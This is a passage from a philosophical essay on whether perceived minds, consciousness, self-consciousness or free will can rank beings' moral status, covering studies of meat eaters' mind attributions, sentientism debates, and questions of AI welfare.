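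Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 meat eaters recruited online, after registering their methods in advance. The correlation between mind and willingness to eat was almost the same as before (–0.45). The effect of the abattoir description was a little smaller, at *d* = 0.30 compared with 0.40 in the original, where *d* is the size of a difference relative to how much it varies from person to person. They did not repeat the third study. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

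| What participants compared or expected | Mind rating, first animal | Mind rating, second animal |
|---|---|---|
| Grazing animal, then animal bound for the abattoir (Bastian and colleagues) | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Grazing animal, then animal bound for the abattoir (Jacobs and colleagues) | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Tasting apples before the second rating (Bastian and colleagues) | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| Tasting meat before the second rating (Bastian and colleagues) | 4.31 | 4.03 |

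The abattoir study and its replication share a weakness. The grazing animal always came first, so ratings might have fallen simply because people were doing the task a second time. The apple group's ratings stayed almost level, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Because of this weakness, the third study is the best evidence that people lower their estimate of a mind when they have something to gain, but it still needs a replication as large as the one Jacobs and colleagues ran for the others.

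The effects are also small. "Denial of mind" is a strong phrase for a drop of 0.15 on a seven-point scale, especially when participants still rated the animal due to be killed above the midpoint. The pattern is also mostly a difference between animals rather than between people. When Jacobs and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings over all the animals, participants who attributed more mind to animals were hardly any less willing to eat them (a correlation of –0.06). Another team, using a list made up largely of mammals and birds, had found no link between perceived mind and edibility.

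### Victims of one's own group

A similar effect might occur when the victims are people. In *Not quite human*, Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006) studied "infrahumanization", which means attributing fewer uniquely human emotions, such as shame or nostalgia, to members of another group. In one study, participants read a story in which many extraterrestrials died, and humans either were or weren't responsible. They then rated how strongly the extraterrestrials felt each of 59 emotions. Two further studies used real history, asking British participants about Indigenous Australians and white Americans about Native Americans. Castano and Giner-Sorolla reported that participants infrahumanized the victims when their own group was responsible, but not when they merely knew about the deaths. People who felt collective guilt were no more or less likely to infrahumanize the victims.

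Čehajić and colleagues reported something similar in *What do I Care?*, with 124 participants in Chile and 158 in a study about the Bosnian war. Reminding people of their own group's responsibility increased empathy by making them feel responsible, but also decreased it by leading them to attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims.

More recent work casts doubt on these results. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* that several earlier samples were small, that one consisted of teenagers from a single school, and that the crucial statistical test was often not significant. They ran three larger, preregistered studies. In the first, 252 people in Britain read about residents of Lagos. One version described the harm that climate change does there and blamed British residents for it,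 another blamed oil companies, and a third mentioned no harm. The other two studies included exploited clothing workers among the victims. Participants felt more responsible when the text blamed their own group, but they didn't attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims. They thought that people suffering harm felt more negative emotions of every kind.

This suggests that the effect, if it exists, is less general than researchers had assumed. It doesn't show that the original finding was a fluke, because buying cheap clothes is very different from killing, and someone who feels slightly responsible for a distant harm may have little need to think less of the victims.

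The measure also has a problem. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, noticed that even the unpleasant emotions on the usual lists, such as guilt and remorse, tend to reflect well on the person who feels them. In thirteen preregistered experiments with 1,690 people, they broadly reproduced the usual results, then added emotions that reflect badly on people. Participants attributed fewer of the prosocial emotions to the other group and more of the antisocial ones, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human. They seemed to see the other group as nasty rather than as less than human. Vaes, in *Dehumanization after all*, maintains that researchers can separate dehumanization from dislike when they ask about character traits, but this doesn't directly support findings that depend on emotions.

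### When the judgement about minds comes first

Beliefs about minds also affect how people treat others. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), Rai, Valdesolo and Graham found that dehumanizing descriptions of strangers made participants more willing to hurt them for money, but no more willing to hurt them for behaving immorally. Holzmeister and colleagues reported a successful replication in 2024. The original paper also contained evidence for the opposite order. Participants who imagined hurting a stranger for money came to see the stranger as less human without being prompted to.

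The difference between the two kinds of violence makes sense, because only an agent can deserve punishment. So people can dominate others without thinking that those others lack minds. Enock and colleagues note that Nazi propaganda often described Jewish people as treacherous and corrupt, words that would make no sense for a rat or a machine. Someone who persecutes a group for its supposed treachery is attributing considerable agency to its members.

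Inventing a being and varying its capacities is a cleaner way to test whether beliefs about minds raise moral concern. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that did this with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant. Some versions described Corion as autonomous, able to turn itself on and change its own goals, while others described it as sentient, able to enjoy a cool breeze. Participants then said how people should treat robots and AI systems in general, including whether these systems deserve respect.

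Both capacities raised moral consideration. When the researchers varied only autonomy, support for treating AIs well rose by *d* = 0.44. When they varied only sentience, the effect was 0.24, just short of statistical significance, but sentience had a clear effect in the two larger experiments that varied both. Participants gave the least consideration after reading about a Corion with neither capacity. If each extra capacity raised a being's rank, a Corion with both should have produced more consideration than a Corion with one, but it did not do so consistently. Autonomy also made AI seem more threatening in every experiment that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three. A being that seems able to run its own life may therefore attract both more respect and more fear.

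Participants had no stake in how much mind Corion had, and the researchers told them what it could do. The experiments show how people respond to a mind when they accept that it exists, which is different from how they respond when they have something to lose by accepting it.

Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked in *Humans First* (2022) whether perceived mental capacities explain why people put humans above other animals. In six studies with more than 2,000 participants, most people gave priority to humans even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. Participants did give more weight to individuals with higher capacities when everything else was equal, but they cared about capacities more when judging animals than when judging humans. So for many people, the belief that animals have lesser minds can't be the whole reason for ranking them lower. Some participants thought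 that members of any species should put their own kind first, which doesn't place humans above animals, while others regarded humans as more valuable in an absolute sense.

### What a self-serving origin can prove

Suppose a pig farmer says that pigs hardly feel anything. A critic might reply that the farmer would believe this whether or not it were true, because it lets him do his job with a clear conscience. This is a debunking argument, meant to weaken a belief by explaining where it came from, without directly arguing that it is false.

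We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much such an argument can achieve. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that an animal has or lacks some capacity. A neutral observer would report the capacity missing 90 per cent of the time if it were missing and 30 per cent of the time if it were present. If she reports it missing, the probability that it is missing rises from 50 to 75 per cent. An observer with a farm to protect would report it missing 95 per cent of the time if it were missing and 85 per cent of the time if it were present, so his report raises the probability only to about 53 per cent. Learning about his motive therefore brings the probability most of the way back to 50 per cent, but not below it. His motive also doesn't weaken any independent evidence that the animal lacks the capacity, and a self-interested belief can still be true, as a gardener's belief that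 thistles feel nothing presumably is.

The meat experiments support only a modest version of this argument. They suggest that a motive can shift a rating by a fraction of a point, which leaves most of the gap that people see between cows and humans unexplained. Bastian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a lifetime of eating meat might gradually change how people see animals, and that farmers and slaughterhouse workers might come to regard animals as relatively mindless. This is plausible, and it would make the bias much larger than a single laboratory session can show.

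A change in ratings also doesn't show which rating was more accurate. Perhaps the picture of a cow grazing peacefully makes people sentimental, and mentioning the abattoir corrects for that. This seems unlikely for the students waiting to taste roast meat, because those waiting for apples wrote the same essay and barely changed their ratings. The prospect of eating meat gave the first group a motive to change their ratings but no new information about cows.

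Critics of the farmer have motives too. Bastian and colleagues cite evidence that people attribute minds to animals more readily when they feel in need of company, and Jacobs and colleagues suggest that vegetarians might be motivated to attribute more mind to the animals that others eat. Someone who has given up pork would not want to learn that pigs feel nothing. If we discount the farmer's opinion because of his motives, we should examine everyone else's motives too, and rely as much as possible on evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as how pigs behave when injured or what they will work to avoid.

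Such evidence is harder to find for an evaluative premise, like the claim that reason makes a being superior. If the main support for that premise is that it seems right to reasoning beings, an explanation of why it would seem right to them even if it were false seriously weakens the case for it.

Bernard Williams and Julian Savulescu disagreed in this way about species. As *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* recounts, Williams thought that "it's a human being" gives us a reason to favour someone, while "he's white" does not. Savulescu replied that the first answer probably seems compelling to us because we are human, and that the second may seem just as compelling to white supremacists. This reply works against anyone who treats the intuition as evidence that humans are objectively more important. But Williams thought humans can only value things from a human point of view, so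 he could accept Savulescu's explanation and still favour humans. Someone who defends favouring humans in this way is like a father who feeds his own child first, and is no longer claiming that pigs rank below us.

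## Does consciousness place one being above another?

Philosophers usually use consciousness to decide which beings have moral status at all, rather than to rank them. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Singer took up the idea in *Animal Liberation*, where he argued that a being must be able to suffer and enjoy things to have any interests. The animal rights campaigner Richard Ryder later named the view sentientism.

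The usual argument that consciousness places one being above another has three steps. A being has moral status only if it has interests. It has interests only if things can go better or worse for it from its own point of view. A being that experiences nothing has no point of view. The second step is the controversial one, and anyone who thinks a tree has a good of its own will reject it.

Sentientists disagree about what sort of experience a being needs for moral status. Inclusive sentientists think any capacity for consciousness is enough. Affective sentientists think a being must be capable of experiences that feel good or bad. They agree about pigs, which presumably have both capacities, and about thistles, which presumably have neither, so philosophers have had to use imaginary beings to show where the views differ.

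### A person without experience

A philosophical zombie behaves and functions just like a human but has no experience. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies. He thinks we should save the human, and he is even surer of this when there is only one zombie. He then considers a choice between killing one chicken and killing a whole planet of zombies. If zombies have no moral status, we should save the chicken. Chalmers finds his intuitions about this case unclear, and says that in practice he would kill the chicken.

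One of his explanations is moral uncertainty. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens, a planet of eight billion zombies has the same expected importance as eight million chickens. He also suggests that intelligence, rationality or agency might give a being some status even without experience. But we may be bad at imagining zombies. A zombie on the track would beg us to stop the trolley, and it is hard to keep believing that it has no experience. If our discomfort comes from how we recognise minds, it is not evidence that we owe zombies anything.

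### A person without pleasure or pain

Chalmers's second invented being is the Vulcan, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan consciously perceives, thinks and acts, but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. It may still have goals, such as advancing science. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that killing one is roughly as bad as killing a human. If he is right, affective sentientism is false.

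He supports this intuition by comparing Vulcans with people whose feelings are very faint. Some real people partly fit this description. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, can't feel physical pain and feels little or no fear or sadness, though she has plenty of pleasant feelings. Suppose someone with barely any feelings, good or bad, matters as much as anyone else. Chalmers asks how removing the last trace of feeling could then make such a huge moral difference. If we say instead that this person matters only a fraction as much, we seem to be ranking actual people by how strongly they feel, which he also finds monstrous.

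An affective sentientist could answer the first question by pointing out that a thief can steal from someone who owns a single coin but not from someone who owns nothing. A tiny difference in amount can therefore determine whether a certain kind of wrong is possible. The second is harder to answer and will matter again when we ask whether feelings can rank beings.

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies denies that Vulcans have any moral status. He points out that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save an hour's drive, although a rainforest has no welfare. Things can matter because of what they mean to others. Chalmers replies that even if we stipulate that the Vulcan's death would affect nobody else, killing it would still be about as bad.

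Smithies then describes the Blob, an alien that drifts around on the ocean floor. It has sensations and simple thoughts, such as "That is red", but it is indifferent to everything, including whether it goes on existing. Moving red objects closer to it or taking them away would neither benefit nor harm it. Smithies explains this by the resonance constraint, the principle that something can be good for a being only if it connects with what that being wants for its own sake. Chalmers is unsure about a being with only simple sensations. He tentatively proposes that any consciousness gives partial moral status and that conscious thought gives full status. He concedes that evidence of conscious thought in other animals might challenge this, since they would then qualify for full status too.

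Unlike the Blob, a Vulcan pursues goals, so it may seem to want things. But if wanting something only means being disposed to bring it about, zombies want things too, and Chalmers can't use wanting to explain why Vulcans have moral status and zombies don't. Smithies thinks wanting requires more. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no satisfaction from turning the radio on. His disposition explains why he does it but gives him no reason to. Smithies concludes that a motive can justify an action only if there is some feeling behind it.

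Chalmers answers that a Vulcan scientist isn't much like the man with the radios, because she judges that her research is important. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and hold that either can occur without the other. This makes the Vulcan's behaviour intelligible, but a zombie could make a functionally identical judgement. Chalmers replies that things are genuinely meaningful only to conscious beings. Smithies objected that an earlier version of this idea assumes what it should explain. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, also finds that granting Vulcans moral status creates pressure to give up the consciousness requirement altogether.

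Both positions therefore have a drawback. Someone who grants moral status to Vulcans needs a good reason to deny it to zombies, and someone who denies it to both has to say that killing a thoughtful, friendless Vulcan wrongs nobody. The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests a way to reduce the second drawback. It separates whether Vulcans matter from whether their lives contain anything good or bad. Even if their lives contain neither, that lack might be bad for them compared with the life they could have had, and we would have strong reasons to give them the capacity to feel.

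The disagreement makes little difference for animals. Chalmers thinks that feeling was among the first forms of consciousness to evolve, so nearly every conscious animal probably has it.

### Desire without experience

Kammerer argues in *Ethics without sentience* that consciousness probably has no special moral importance. He assumes that the mind is entirely material, so he thinks consciousness either doesn't exist or is some physical process that seems very different to us when we look inward. If it doesn't exist, it can't give anyone moral status. If it does exist, he sees two problems.

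There may be no fact about which animals are conscious. Suppose that human consciousness turns out to be a way of broadcasting information across the brain. A fish's brain will do something similar in some respects and different in others. No further fact would settle whether the similarity is close enough to count as consciousness, so we would have to decide how to use the word "conscious". It would be disturbing if the wrongness of hurting the fish depended on that decision.

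The other problem is with our reasons for caring about experience. We are sure that pain is bad because our own pain seems so obviously bad when we introspect. Kammerer asks why we should trust introspection on this if it misleads us about what pain is.

Kammerer suggests that we base moral status on desire instead. An animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and it continues. We can define desire by what it does, so scientists could in principle discover who has it. Kammerer doesn't want desire to create another sharp division. On some views even bacteria value things in a rudimentary way, while humans can care about someone and also want to go on caring. He thinks the more sophisticated desires matter more.

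Leonard Dung has defended sentientism against both arguments, and Kammerer maintains them in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). The argument from introspection seems weaker. People knew that burns were awful long before they knew anything about nerves, and we could be badly wrong about what pain is made of and still be right that it is awful. The problem of indeterminacy is more serious, but it may also apply to desire. Defining desire by its function still leaves borderline cases, such as whether a bacterium that swims towards sugar wants it.

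Others reach a similar position from different starting points. Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, holds that mental states that may not be felt can do much to ground moral standing. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini apply the idea to artificial agents built on language models. According to Veit's summary in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, they argue that current models seem to lack consciousness but still have wellbeing on theories that define it as getting what one wants or having certain objective goods. Some philosophers would start from rational agency and count a reasoner that felt nothing as a person, but that claim is more about free will than desire.

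The main objection to all these views is that desires defined by their function are too easy to have. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, so by this definition it wants to win. If someone unplugs it during a game, its desire is frustrated, but nobody seems to have lost anything. Defenders can require memory, planning and richer goals, but it is unclear why adding these to a program that isn't anybody would produce somebody for whom the frustration was bad. Veit concludes that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini fail to show that welfare is possible without consciousness, and that their view has stranger consequences than the one they reject. The objection is powerful, but it relies on the conviction about experience that Kammerer tells us to distrust.

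### Can one being be more conscious than another?

Even if consciousness is necessary for moral status, it doesn't follow that more of it gives a higher status. In *Do simulated lives matter?*, a chapter of his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers allows that minimally conscious beings, perhaps ants, might have only a minimal status, but he writes that consciousness "at least gets them in the door". To rank conscious beings by how conscious they are, we need to know what "more conscious" means. It could mean that a being's experiences are more intense, richer or more unified, or that they include an awareness of itself.

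How intensely a being feels matters to how we should treat it. If a pig's pain is worse than a woman's, we have more reason to relieve the pig's, other things being equal. That follows from equal consideration and requires no difference in rank. If intense feelings gave a being a higher status, people with muted feelings would have a weaker claim not to be killed than people with stronger feelings, and an animal that felt everything more intensely than we do would outrank us.

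Richer conscious experience doesn't place one being above another. Many birds see ultraviolet light and dogs smell things we never notice, but that doesn't place them above us. Nor does a sighted person have a higher moral status than a blind person. Richer experience can give a being more to enjoy and more to lose, but we can take those interests into account without giving them extra weight.

As for unity, surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, patients seem to have experiences on one side of the brain that aren't connected to those on the other. Nobody concludes that the operation lowered their moral status. If it left two streams of consciousness, there might now be two subjects to consider, which would be a reason for more concern.

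In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that states of consciousness differ along several dimensions, so we can't place them all in one order. Doctors and scientists often speak of levels, with coma at the bottom, then sleep or sedation, and ordinary wakefulness at the top. But it isn't clear, for example, whether a vivid dreamer who has rich experiences but little control over her thoughts is more conscious than a drowsy patient who can follow simple instructions but experiences very little.

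Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton extended this approach to other species in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020). They proposed five dimensions: richness of perception, richness of feeling, unity at a time, unity across time and self-consciousness. Each species would have a profile across these dimensions, and no single scale could rank species as more or less conscious. Andrew Lee, in *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), replied that the common objections to degrees of consciousness fail. He thinks most theories of consciousness imply degrees, but whether consciousness has them depends on which theory is true.

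Even if Lee is right, a ranking would still need a reason to think that a higher degree of consciousness brings a higher status. That link could have implausible results under integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration in a physical system and assigns every system a degree of it. Kammerer notes that on this theory some very simple networks, if somebody built them, would be more conscious than a human. Most people would sooner doubt the theory, or doubt that degree of consciousness determines status, than give such a network a stronger right to life than their own.

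In *Consciousness and its Place in a “Natural Hierarchy”*, Ingensiep criticizes some people's view that consciousness is the highest thing in nature, so that whoever has more of it stands higher. Ingensiep objects that this view presents our own standpoint as an impartial description of nature. We each know our own consciousness from the inside, in a way we know nothing else, but this doesn't show that consciousness has a special place in nature.

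### Self-consciousness and the wrong of killing

Self-consciousness is the trait most often said to raise one conscious being above another. Valadez's *Problems with Sentientist Politics* uses DeGrazia's distinction between three forms of it: awareness of one's own body, of one's place in a group and of one's own mental states. Any animal that moves around and can tell its own body from food probably has the first. Apes and dolphins show much more of the second than solitary lizards do.

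The third is difficult to test. Experimenters asked a dolphin called Natua to tell high sounds from low ones, then made the sounds more and more alike. They gave him a button for skipping a trial. He answered the easy trials quickly, but hesitated over the hard ones and used the button. Valadez reasonably takes this to mean that Natua noticed his own uncertainty. But an animal might also learn that in-between sounds rarely bring a reward, and skip them without thinking about its own mind. There is some evidence of this ability even in rats and honeybees.

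Valadez concludes that sentient animals should have different levels of moral status, with higher levels based on greater vulnerability and need, not greater worth. A chimpanzee that can remember past episodes may suffer lifelong trauma from an abusive childhood, while a frog probably can't. This is a good reason to give chimpanzees protections that frogs don't need, but it doesn't require us to give a chimpanzee's pain more weight than an equal pain in a frog. Equal consideration can therefore explain most of the differences in status.

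One version of the argument that self-consciousness makes killing worse comes from Michael Tooley's *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), which connects rights with desires. Roughly, a being can have a right to something only if it can want it. Tooley argued that to want to go on existing, a being needs the concept of a self that lasts through time and has to believe that it is such a self. He made exceptions for people who are asleep or whose desires someone has distorted. A kitten could have a right not to be tortured, since it can want pain to stop, but it would have no serious right to life. Tooley accepted that the same was true of newborn babies.

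Singer argues in *Practical Ethics* that a self-conscious being can want to go on living and can make plans for its future, and that killing it thwarts those preferences. On his account, a being that lives from moment to moment has no preferences about its future to thwart.

According to McMahan, a victim loses less by dying if it is less closely connected, through memory, desire and intention, with the future it would have had. To use invented numbers, suppose a woman and a pig would each have had a future containing 100 units of good. If the strength of the woman's connection with her future is 0.9 and the strength of the pig's is 0.2, the woman loses 90 units by dying and the pig loses 20.

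These are differences in how much the victim loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such differences aren't in themselves evidence of a difference in rank. McMahan also believes that persons have a higher status, but he needs other arguments for this, such as the case of the contented cow.

Tooley's view is closer to a ranking, because a being either has a serious right to life or lacks one, however good its future would be. But the right protects only the being's continued existence, so it doesn't make a person's headache more important than a kitten's. Kant went further and held that being able to think "I" raises humans above all other living things on earth, though he had reason in mind as much as awareness.

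The argument from desire also has a gap, because a pig can be worse off without a future even if it has no concept of its future self. If it would have enjoyed rooting around in the woods next spring, killing it takes that away. Self-consciousness may increase the loss, as McMahan's account implies, but Tooley needs the stronger claim that a being without self-consciousness can have no serious right to life.

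### Judging minds from outside

We have to infer what each being experiences, though so far we have mostly assumed that we know. *Moral Status* describes the usual method, which is to argue by analogy from humans. When researchers put an irritating chemical on the lips of fish, the fish behaved as if in pain, but less so after receiving morphine. Many vertebrates also have the brain receptors through which drugs called benzodiazepines relieve anxiety in humans.

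The inference becomes weaker as the animals become less like us. Hermit crabs will put up with a stronger electric shock before leaving a better shell, and Birch takes trade-offs of this kind as evidence of sentience. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), reviewing Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* and two other books in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that chess programs also make trade-offs, as do people when they adjust their balance while walking, mostly without awareness. Theories of consciousness also disagree about which parts of the brain matter. Birch counts adult insects as possibly sentient partly because they have a structure called the central complex, which is not fully developed in larvae. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the connections throughout a network might draw the line elsewhere.

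A ranking based on consciousness has all these errors and some of its own. To decide whether a crab may qualify for moral concern, we need to know whether it probably feels anything, but to rank it we also need to know how much it feels. Suppose we are 50 per cent confident that crabs feel pain, and think that if they do, their worst pain might be anything from a hundredth as bad as ours to just as bad. Then we have a good reason not to boil one alive, but hardly any idea where to rank it. The experiments on meat eaters suggest that people may settle such doubts in whatever way suits them.

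Birch responds to the uncertainty with precautions that don't require a ranking. He calls a being a sentience candidate if there is evidence of a realistic possibility that it is sentient and we know enough to identify what might harm it and design protections. His list includes all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects. He proposes three principles. We should avoid causing gratuitous suffering, on purpose or through negligence. It is negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. Informed panels of ordinary citizens should help decide what is proportionate, and reconsider when the evidence changes.

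Birch opens the book with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly assumed she was unconscious. They intubated her without sedation for months, which was agonising. Birch thinks that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do worse harm than taking unnecessary precautions.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that Bainbridge should have had sedation, but they point out that we don't need a special principle of caution to say so. Sedation had little downside, and even a small chance of such suffering outweighed it. A distinctively precautionary principle would sometimes require us to give up more than the expected harm. For example, it might require giving up 10 units of good to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, an expected loss of only 5. They also ask why we should be more cautious about causing harm than about restricting people's freedom, and they expect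 that human panels would judge proportionality in humans' favour.

These criticisms of the details are fair, but the proposal still has an advantage over a ranking. Someone who accepts the proposal can protect a crab without first deciding whether the crab's pain is a tenth or a thousandth as bad as ours.

Precaution may still require a great deal when the numbers are large. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that there are about 10 million trillion insects. If each had only a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, their combined capacity would equal that of 10 trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number now alive. On a view that gives moral concern in proportion to this capacity, insects might then be our highest priority. But that priority would rest on their combined capacity, and would not give any single insect a higher status than a single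 person.

### Artificial minds in 2026

The same uncertainty applies to artificial intelligence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in April 2026 that nobody knows which entities are conscious or how to test for it. They think it reasonable to predict that AI systems will soon match or exceed humans in conscious practical deliberation. Birch would treat a system as a sentience candidate if it had the features that certain computational theories associate with consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who believes that conscious AI is far off and perhaps impossible, but that it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility.

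The dispute about Vulcans will have practical consequences if conscious AI arrives. Chalmers thinks engineers may be closer to building machines that perceive and think than machines that have feelings. An AI that thought consciously but felt nothing would have no moral status according to Smithies, but might have full moral status according to Chalmers.

Ranking beings by mental sophistication could also place some artificial minds above humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that humans are just above the threshold that gives them priority over every other animal, while denying that a more sophisticated artificial mind could cross a higher one. One of them is tempted to give up humanity's usual priority, while the other would rather revise the principles that threaten it.

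### Lower subjects and things that are not subjects

If sentientism is true, a stone has no welfare or interests at all, so it has no place, not even the lowest, on the scale where pigs and people have theirs. Similarly, someone with no savings is poor, but a stone isn't, because it isn't the kind of thing that could have savings.

A crab that feels only a little still differs from the stone, because what happens to the crab matters for its own sake. Even if the hierarchy view is right and the crab's pain counts for less than an equal pain in a person, it is still a reason not to boil the crab. People who call animals "lower" sometimes treat them as if they felt nothing, but a low rank doesn't support this, because a being has to be a subject to rank as a lower one.

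## Does free will place one being above another?

Pigs, crabs and people may all be conscious, so philosophers who wanted to place humans above every other animal have usually looked for something else, often free will. In 1647 René Descartes wrote to Queen Christina of Sweden that free will is the noblest thing we can have, because it makes us in a way equal to God. He had explained why six years earlier in the Fourth Meditation (reproduced in LibreTexts' *Letters written in 1645-50*). He could easily imagine a better understanding and memory than his own, which he found weak and limited, but he couldn't conceive of a greater will, since the will is just the ability to accept or reject an idea and to pursue or avoid a goal. He believed that God knows more and can do more, but God's will, considered in itself, seemed to him no greater than his own.

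If the will has no degrees, it can't place one person above another. Descartes more or less accepted this in *The Passions of the Soul* (1649). He wrote that people who value themselves only for using their will well don't despise anyone, because they assume that everyone else could do the same. He didn't apply this to other animals, which he regarded as machines.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) that humans differ from other animals only by degree in understanding, and that the real difference is free agency. He thought animals follow their instincts, while a human feels the same urges but knows that he can resist them. A pigeon, he wrote, would starve beside a dish of good meat, and a cat on a heap of grain, though either could live on the food it ignored. Yet he did not think this difference allowed us to treat animals however we liked. In the preface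 to the same work, he said that animals should have a share in natural right because they can feel, and that this gives them a right not to suffer needless mistreatment from us.

Kant came closer to saying that free will places one being above another. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he based human dignity on autonomy, a rational being's capacity to govern itself by laws it gives itself. He argued that a being with dignity, unlike a thing with a price, can't be replaced by something of equal value. His *Anthropology* (1798) opens by claiming that the ability to think "I" raises humans above all other living things and makes them persons, so they differ entirely in rank and dignity from things such as irrational animals, "with which one can do as one likes".

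Kant did set some limits on how people may treat animals. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, explains that Kant thought someone who tortures a dog violates a duty to himself rather than to the dog, because cruelty weakens the shared feeling that helps him treat other people well. Birch objects that this makes the duty depend on psychological facts that could have been different. A person incapable of empathy has none to lose, so it seems he could torture dogs without violating any duty.

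### Three things called free will

Suppose a woman has promised to drive a friend to hospital. She wakes up tired, thinks about staying in bed, and gets up. Philosophers have meant at least three things by saying she got up of her own free will.

They may mean that prior causes did not fully determine her decision. Her upbringing, her character and the state of her brain may have influenced her, but together they left it open whether she would get up. If determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, nobody has free will in this sense.

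Or they may mean that she responds to reasons. If her friend had phoned to cancel, she would have gone back to sleep. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons, including some moral ones. The woman could meet this condition even if determinism is true. Descartes seems to have had a similar view. He wrote in the Fourth Meditation that he is freer the more clearly he sees what is true and good, and that choosing when no reason points either way is the poorest kind of freedom.

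Harry Frankfurt asks whether a being cares which of its desires leads it to act. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and hopes he will act on his desire to stay off the drug rather than his desire to take it. The other never asks himself which desire he would rather act on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a being that may be very clever at getting what it wants but has no views about what to want. Frankfurt thinks all nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons too.

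In Frankfurt's account, a person is someone who cares which of their desires they act on, and having free will means being able to act on the desires one wants to act on. The reluctant addict, who takes the drug despite wanting to resist the craving, is therefore a person whose will isn't free. If rank depended on free will in this sense, people would lose rank by becoming addicted. Someone who wants to use Frankfurt's work to rank beings would do better to appeal to the capacity to care about one's desires, which the reluctant addict still has.

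Ranking beings by free will is a problem under all three meanings. If free will requires independence from prior causes, perhaps nobody has it. If it is one of the other two abilities, it seems to come in degrees, and some animals or machines may have it too.

### If nobody has free will

In 1994 Galen Strawson argued that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. The woman got up because of what she is like, including that she takes promises seriously. To be ultimately responsible for getting up, she would have to be responsible for being like that, which would require her to have somehow chosen it. But she would have made that choice because of what she was like at the time, and so on back to a childhood in which she chose nothing. If a random event in her brain made the difference, she got up by luck, and that wouldn't make her ultimately responsible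 either.

Derk Pereboom reached a similar conclusion in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) by comparing four versions of a murder. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Professor Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason this way. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the last, ordinary causes did. Each time, Plum responds to reasons and acts on desires he endorses. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first version, and that no change from one version to the next is big enough to make him responsible. He allows that someone might be responsible if she could cause her own choices without anything causing her to make them, but he thinks our best physics gives us little reason to believe such people exist.

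If Strawson and Pereboom are right, the woman and the pig both lack this kind of free will, so it can't place her above the pig. Birch raises the same worry about Kant, whose demanding notion of rationality seems to require a free will incompatible with determinism. Birch writes that one might wonder whether even humans have it.

The sceptics' conclusion also casts doubt on whether moral status ever depended on this kind of freedom. If we became convinced that nobody has it, we might stop thinking that murderers deserve to suffer, as Pereboom recommends, but we would hardly conclude that torturing the woman no longer wronged her.

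The obvious defence is to reject scepticism about free will. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 11 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that we have no free will. About 59 per cent thought that free will is compatible with determinism, and about 19 per cent favoured a free will that determinism would rule out. So most of those who reject the scepticism also reject the claim that free will requires independence from prior causes.

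Kant offers a subtler defence, arguing that a being that can act only under the idea of its own freedom is, for practical purposes, really free. While the woman is deciding whether to get up, she has to treat the decision as open, whatever physicists might say about her brain. A pig presumably never considers the matter. Kant's argument describes well what deciding is like, but it doesn't establish that her decision was independent of anything. She may have to treat it as open only because she doesn't yet know what she will do.

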